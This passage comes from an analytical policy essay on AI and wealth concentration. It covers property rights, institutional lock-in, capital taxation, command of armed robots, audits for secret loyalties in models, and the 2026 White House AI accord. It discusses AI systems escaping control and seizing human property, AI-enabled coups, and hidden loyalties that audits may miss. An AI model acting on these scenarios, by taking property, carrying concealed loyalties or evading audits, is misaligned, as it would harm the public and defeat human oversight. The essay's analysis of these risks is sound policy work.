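Some landowners kept up, though. The Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and it is still among the richest in Britain. Other aristocrats bought railway shares or had coal under their land. Millidge's objection therefore seems to apply most to people who hold a single kind of asset, such as a house or the shares of one chipmaker. It applies less to the very large private investors in Trammell and Patel's account, who can invest in new firms early. If those investors keep up and everyone else falls behind, new technology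 would displace many of the rich and still widen the gap.

### Would AI systems let people keep what they own?

The objection becomes more serious if AI systems own the new capital, because people's share of wealth could then shrink without any theft. If human and AI wealth both earned 25% a year, and the AI systems that managed human fortunes kept 2% of them annually as a fee, people would own less than half of their original share after 35 years and less than 1% of it after about 230 years. Human fortunes would still grow by more than 22% a year, so their owners might not object.

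AI systems that escaped control might ignore people's property claims. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd to assume that highly capable AI would stay under human control and obey the property law of 2025. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, compares relying on legal ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

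Guive Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that AI systems would have good reasons to respect human property. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own things. Because they would then depend on secure property themselves, they would hesitate to undermine it by robbing humans, even those who did no useful work and lived off land and shares.

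Assadi's main example is Alaska, where all property is worth something like $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide the property among themselves, and the Alaskans could not win a war to stop them. He thinks the other states refrain because everyone would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for part of the collapse.

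Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objects that Alaskans and other Americans are alike in a way that people and AI systems are not. If humans produced nothing, AI systems could agree to take only from those who aren't useful, and so rob humans while still trusting one another. Assadi answers that every AI system can expect better ones to make it obsolete, so by helping to rob the useless it would set a precedent for being robbed later itself. He adds that if engineers could keep AI systems from becoming obsolete by upgrading them, they might be able to upgrade humans too. Filan replies that AI systems are probably much easier to upgrade, since engineers can record their training data and look inside them.

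As Filan suspects, robbing one group need not alarm everyone else. In 1832 Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, and in 1838 the federal government drove most of the Cherokee out. White Georgians didn't stop investing in their own farms, because the law took property only from a group they didn't belong to. AI systems could probably find an equally clear line between themselves and humans.

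Even if Assadi's argument is right, human owners might not remain the richest. He explains why AI systems might not take human property. But if AI systems earned wages and saved most of them, their wealth would grow faster than that of humans who spent theirs. By the formula for two fortunes, human owners would then hold a smaller and smaller share of the economy, even with their property safe.

### What would make an order irreversible

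Any later tax, invention or war can make a projection of a forever constant ratio wrong. A society is locked in only if such events no longer happen or no longer matter. That is a very demanding standard. A social order with a 1% chance of collapse each year has even odds of lasting 69 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need to keep that chance below about one in 1.4 million a year.

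No human institution has come near that. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, says in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case. No in-depth technical report supported it when he wrote, though he could point to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel then developed the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which argues that AGI would make extremely long-lasting institutions technically possible but does not claim that anyone is likely to build one.

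Institutions change today, they argue, because founders die, their successors want different things, and written rules leave room for interpretation. AI systems could remove these causes of change if engineers knew how to align them. The systems need not age, and an institution could store its goals digitally in far more detail than any constitution, perhaps including AI systems that understood what the founders meant and could answer questions about new cases.

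An institution can also find and repair errors by comparing digital copies of its goals. If it keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of damage in a given year, and always restores the odd one out to match the other two, the chance that two are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance that three are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. Extra copies protect only against accidents that strike each copy separately, because a mistake or a secret loyalty in the original would be in all of them.

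The institution would also need enough power to defeat every rebel and rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore consider one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend. They think that such an institution, run by loyal AI systems, could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. The remaining dangers would include a hostile alien civilisation, or a decision by the institution itself to allow change.

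Secure property is far from enough to lock in inequality. It stops people from taking an owner's assets, but it doesn't stop them from building something more valuable, and it gives the owner no control over the parliament or the machines that define what he owns. If each of today's roughly 3,000 billionaires, a figure Alexander mentions, had a perfectly safe estate, their relative fortunes would still rise and fall with differences in saving and luck. To keep their ranking fixed, they would have to agree on rules that nobody could later change and hand enforcement to a power stronger than any of them. Governments that can seize a fortune today would have to join the agreement or be overpowered.

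Rich people would have conflicting interests in such an agreement. An owner whose fortune is growing faster than other owners' fortunes would benefit from letting shares keep changing, while one who is falling behind would want to fix everyone's share before he loses more. Both might agree to shut out newcomers and tax collectors, which would preserve the gap between owners and everyone else while still letting the owners compete. But whoever set up the institution would choose what it preserved, so if voters controlled it at the time, they could use the same technology to make a wealth tax permanent.

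## What could keep protection public and wealth open to challenge?

Voters who wanted fortunes to stay open to challenge could change who owns the machines, who may command armed ones, and who else has AI good enough to resist them. They would not need an institution that lasts a million years. Any such measure could fail because it transfers the owners' power to a government that could abuse it, or because it depends on leverage that workers and voters will have lost by the time they need it.

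### From charity to off-switches

Trammell and Ho think the main proposals for sharing AI wealth differ chiefly in how much control citizens would get over the capital itself. They order the proposals from least control to most, starting with philanthropy, which gives citizens none. Next is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out or spends the dividends. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them. Under the proposal that gives the most control, citizens could also personally shut down some of the machines.

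The differences matter most if whoever makes the payments decides to stop.

| Arrangement | What a citizen controls | What is left if the payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Savings from past gifts |
| Basic income | A vote for the government that pays it | The vote and any savings |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the government that manages the shares | The vote, and a fund that citizens can still fight over |
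| Universal basic capital | Shares, often with votes at company meetings | The shares, while courts and companies recognise them |
| Basic capital with off-switches | Shares and the power to stop certain machines | The switches, while they work |

Alaska shows how weak a citizen's claim on a sovereign fund can be. The state invests oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 its governor vetoed about half of the payment, cutting it to $1,022 a person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. Alaskans could still respond at the polls, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised much larger dividends. That recourse depends on the government having to respect election results.

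One advantage of a fund over a basic income is that it still receives dividends when a company moves abroad. The strongest objection is the power a fund gives the government. A president who controlled the fund's votes could replace the directors of any company that criticised him.

Universal basic capital avoids this, but people may not keep their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for a little cash, and a few buyers collected large stakes. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop people from using their capital in an emergency. Millions of shareholders would also have trouble acting together, and a founder with most of the votes could run the company as before. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund voting as a bloc might give citizens more real control.

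They also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy shares with their basic income. One of their answers is that concentrated ownership endangers everyone, including people who would never think of that danger when deciding what to buy. They compare this with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protected both gun owners and their neighbours from oppression.

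If robots did all the work, citizens could no longer stop production by striking, but off-switches would let them stop some of it. Such switches may be feasible, since ASML can reportedly disable its chipmaking machines remotely. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and they warn that a badly designed system would put critical infrastructure at immense risk.

Suppose a power grid needs 1,000 pieces of equipment to run at once, and a different citizen holds the off switch for each. If each citizen has a one in 1,000 chance of using the switch on a given day, out of anger or by mistake, the grid will work on only 37% of days. A hacker who found one flaw in the switches could turn everything off. Requiring thousands of people to agree before anything shut down would stop a lone saboteur, but it would also give an owner time to bribe or arrest the organisers.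 Switches seem easiest to justify on armed robots, where a wrongful shutdown does less harm than on a power grid, though it could still help an invader.

### Taxing capital when wages shrink

Most of these arrangements need public money, and governments now raise much of theirs from wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the problem into two stages. In the first, AI replaces most workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption, because taxes on the ordinary return to investment discourage investment. A tax on a household's AI subscription or cleaning robot would fit this approach. They would hold back taxes on chips and factory robots, because those taxes make production more expensive.

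A consumption tax barely slows the growth of a fortune whose owner reinvests nearly everything. Suppose the tax adds 50% to all prices. Someone who spends a whole income of $60,000 pays $20,000 of it in tax, or a third. An owner who earns $10 billion and spends $300 million pays $100 million, or 1%. Economists reply that the tax will take the same share of the owner's money whenever he does spend it. This is a good answer if people want wealth only to consume, but a fortune can buy influence for generations even if its owners consume little of it. Korinek and Lockwood do allow a supporting role for capital taxes when inequality is high and consumption taxes work badly.

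They would also tax economic rents heavily. A rent is a return above what an investor needed to make the investment worthwhile, such as the extra profit from a monopoly, so taxing it should not deter investment. But rents are hard to recognise. Suppose ten investors each put $1 billion into a different start-up. Nine lose everything and one gets back $15 billion. The winner's $14 billion profit looks like a rent, but investors who expected to lose 90% of it in tax would never have backed any of the ten companies, because together they would get back only $2.4 billion of their $10 billion.

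In the second stage, AI systems own the capital and use much of the output for purposes of their own, so a tax on human consumption misses most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing tree. Let K be the capital the systems own, G what each unit of it becomes after a year once they have spent what they want, and t the tax rate. Then:

People's consumption this year = t × G × K

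Capital next year = (1 − t) × G × K

A high rate gives people more now and leaves less to grow. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people, the best rate is t = 1 − β, where β is how much they value consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the rate is 4%. Since G includes the capital that survives the year as well as new output, the 4% rate works like an annual wealth tax and takes far more than a 4% income tax would.

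For example, suppose G is 1.2 and the systems own 100. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 in the first year, and their consumption then grows by about 15% a year. A 10% tax gives them 12, growing by 8% a year. People are better off under the higher tax at first, but after about 15 years the lower tax gives them more. The best rate depends on the assumptions, though. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, the best rate in this example is about 11%.

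The model assumes that the AI systems pay the tax. A government would have to collect it from entities that own nearly everything and may run its army, and no tax rate would give it the power to force them to pay. Even if it succeeded, its revenue would come from machines, so it would have less reason to care about its citizens.

A one-time tax on existing capital would not discourage investments that people had already made. But it works only if nobody expects it and everybody believes it will never be repeated, and Korinek and Lockwood reject it as impractical. Some billionaires who saw such a tax coming left California before Proposition 40's residency date. Governments or citizens could instead acquire shares in AI companies early. The shares would act as insurance, since they would pay little if AI stalled and a great deal if it replaced the workers whose wages the state taxes.

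### Who may command armed machines

A tax on owners does little if they can use force to keep the government from collecting it. American law already forbids private armies, but it restricts finished weapons more than the ability to make them. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a company legally builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want substantial oversight of AI weapons development, and they say neither private companies nor a small group of officials should develop these weapons alone. Effective limits would probably also require inspections of large robot factories.

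One objection is that such limits disarm everyone except the state. A government with millions of robots, in a country with no private ones, would need very strong restraints on how it used them.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that military AI obey the law instead of one person, and that no one control enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, and judges could perhaps veto them. But sharing control can also block a legitimate order in an emergency. In an invented example, suppose five officials must vote on any use of robot troops inside the country. Each has a 10% chance of supporting a coup, and in a real emergency each has a 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing.

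| Approvals needed | Chance that a coup gets approval | Chance that the vote blocks a proper order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts only if the five decide independently. If a president can appoint and dismiss all of them, the president's approval is in effect the only one needed. At least some of the five would have to answer to the courts, the legislature or the opposition.

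Requiring AI systems to obey the law has its own weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues admit that it is unclear what an AI system should do when two sides disagree about what the law requires, for example when two people both claim to be president. A ruler with a loyal parliament can also change the law. And machines might enforce an unjust law more strictly than people would. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, opened a crossing in the Berlin Wall that a law-abiding robot would have kept shut. He acted without orders because he did not want to use force against the crowd.

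They also hoped that AI companies could restrain governments through contracts, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic a year later suggests this was too optimistic, because the Pentagon could drop the supplier instead of changing the terms. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

### Checking for hidden loyalties

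Shared command fails if the robots secretly obey someone else. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine a model, its training data and the code used to train it. They also want companies to record how their staff use AI internally, and to protect their models with security that even senior executives can't bypass. Finally, they want armies to buy from several independent developers. This would protect less if those developers all relied on one company's AI to write their code, because their systems could all end up with the same hidden flaw.

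Nobody yet has a test for secret loyalties known to be reliable, and even a fairly good one would leave hard decisions. Suppose one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and an audit catches 80% of those but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest models. A clean result would lower the chance of a secret loyalty from 1% to about 0.2%. But about six out of seven alarms would be false, so a general would be tempted to ignore them, and a government could use one as an excuse to shut down a developer it disliked.

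These protections are worth having even if they are imperfect and someone determined to seize power might remove them. Davidson and colleagues argue that many people who would take power if it fell into their hands would not work for years to get it. Removing an audit or a second signature would also alert rivals.

### What the White House accord requires

The American government has so far left most of this checking to the companies. In the accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team is to make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess it, and a board committee is to receive their reports and see that problems are fixed.

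Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, names no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no common way of testing models. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and help decide what the audit covers. The wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, and does not mention secret loyalties or military robots. The signers want technology that "behaves as intended", but that standard would not rule out a model that a chief executive intended to be secretly loyal to him.

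The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the promises easier to check, though missing one carries no legal penalty.

Stricter oversight may follow. In October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, said it was considering whether to make companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such reports might have shortened the week OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists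 Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth among the members, and says the findings will go to Trump and his chief of staff. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that Congress had not authorised the plan. If AI companies had to report only to the executive branch, the president would learn much more about them, while the bodies meant to restrain him might not.

### Defensive AI for courts and oppositions

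Access to new models already favours the executive branch. An order that Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the federal government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a new model before its release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). A month's head start could let a power company fix its software before criminals get the same model. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government had kept its rules for reviewing models private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release the rules. While they stay confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials favour some companies or use early access for more than defence.

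Subsidies such as OpenAI's help utilities and local governments protect their computers. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties also need good AI because they are supposed to be able to stop an owner or a ruler. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With thousands of AI investigators, a ruler could look for mistakes in every tax return an opponent ever filed, while ignoring the same mistakes by allies. The opponent would need comparable AI to answer the charges, and the judge might need it to read the files.

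Ideally, they would give the public access to AI that is good at strategy and general office work. If that were too dangerous, they would still give access to many people inside the companies, auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. They also recommend that legislatures have their own technical experts. Congress had such experts in its Office of Technology Assessment, but closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year.

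The most serious objection is that a party could use the same tools to break into its rival's network, and each additional user gives thieves another chance to steal access. Somebody also has to decide who qualifies, and a government that controlled the list could leave out its opponents. A fixed rule, such as giving every party with seats in parliament the same access as the ruling party, would leave less room for abuse. If the courts, the legislature and the opposition all used one company's model, a secret loyalty in it could covertly bias the advice all three received, so they would need different suppliers, just as armies would.

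### The case against strong limits

Strict limits on owners could also do harm. A rich person who does not depend on the government's favour can pay for a newspaper, an opposition party or a lawsuit. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in two courts partly because it had money and other customers. If a state owned shares in every large company, taxed away the largest fortunes and inspected every robot factory, few people would have the money and independence to oppose it.

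Dean Ball makes a version of this argument. He thinks people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth, and that governments should act collectively only against a small group of serious risks, as narrowly as they can. Ball works for a company that would be subject to strict limits. But he also says that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, and he rejects complete decentralisation because he thinks nobody is free when any malicious person can easily harm thousands. He wants several centres of power, each strong enough to check the others.

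The argument from growth is that light taxes could leave citizens with more, even if they received a smaller share of the economy. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the lightly taxed one grows by 20% a year while the heavily taxed one grows by 15%. After 20 years, the first is about 38 times its original size and the second about 16 times. Citizens who received a tenth of the first would have more to live on than citizens who received a fifth of the second.

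This argument is a good reason to be careful with taxes on new investment, but a poor one for opposing a ban on private drone armies or a rule that military orders need several signatures, since these would cost the economy little. It also concerns living standards rather than power, and in the example the citizens who live better own a smaller share of everything. Broad share ownership answers the worry about liberty better than a state fund does, because it gives more people money of their own.

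### Acting while people still have leverage

Several of these measures would be much harder to adopt after automation than before it.

| Measure | Power it gives the government | What delay would do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | It can cut off anyone's living | Leaves voters asking for it when owners no longer need them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Votes in many companies | Makes the shares more expensive if AI succeeds |
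| Universal basic capital | Little, once citizens hold the shares | Makes the shares more expensive and their owners stronger |
| Off-switches | Little, unless it keeps a master key | Leaves machines in use that engineers built without them |
| Tax on capital owned by AI systems | Revenue that does not depend on people | May leave nobody able to collect it |
| Limits on private weapons | A monopoly on armed robots | Lets owners arm before police can stop them |
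| Shared command and audits | Little, if other branches take part | Lets a ruler automate the army first |
| Shared defensive AI | A say in who gets access | Leaves courts and opponents behind for a time |

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2025 that taxing machines that replace workers could push inventors towards machines that help workers. Korinek and Lockwood explain that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value, because little of that value is then left for better tools to raise. Governments can wait longest to introduce taxes on AI services, since many countries could collect them through the value-added taxes they already have.

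History gives some reason to expect reform. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes as responses to major economic changes, though he says some came late. Late reform was possible then because governments still needed workers and soldiers.

Acting early also has a drawback, because lawmakers would be writing rules for machines that nobody has built. A rule that future rulers could not remove would also be hard for future voters to correct. One way round this may be to make licences expire, as the East India Company's charters did. A licence to run very large data centres or robot factories could last perhaps five years, and lawmakers could set new conditions at each renewal. An owner who did nothing would then lose the right to operate, whereas under a permanent licence the public has to win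 a political fight to change anything. But a president could threaten to withhold renewal from a critic, so it would be safer for a legislature to decide in public, with a right of appeal to the courts.
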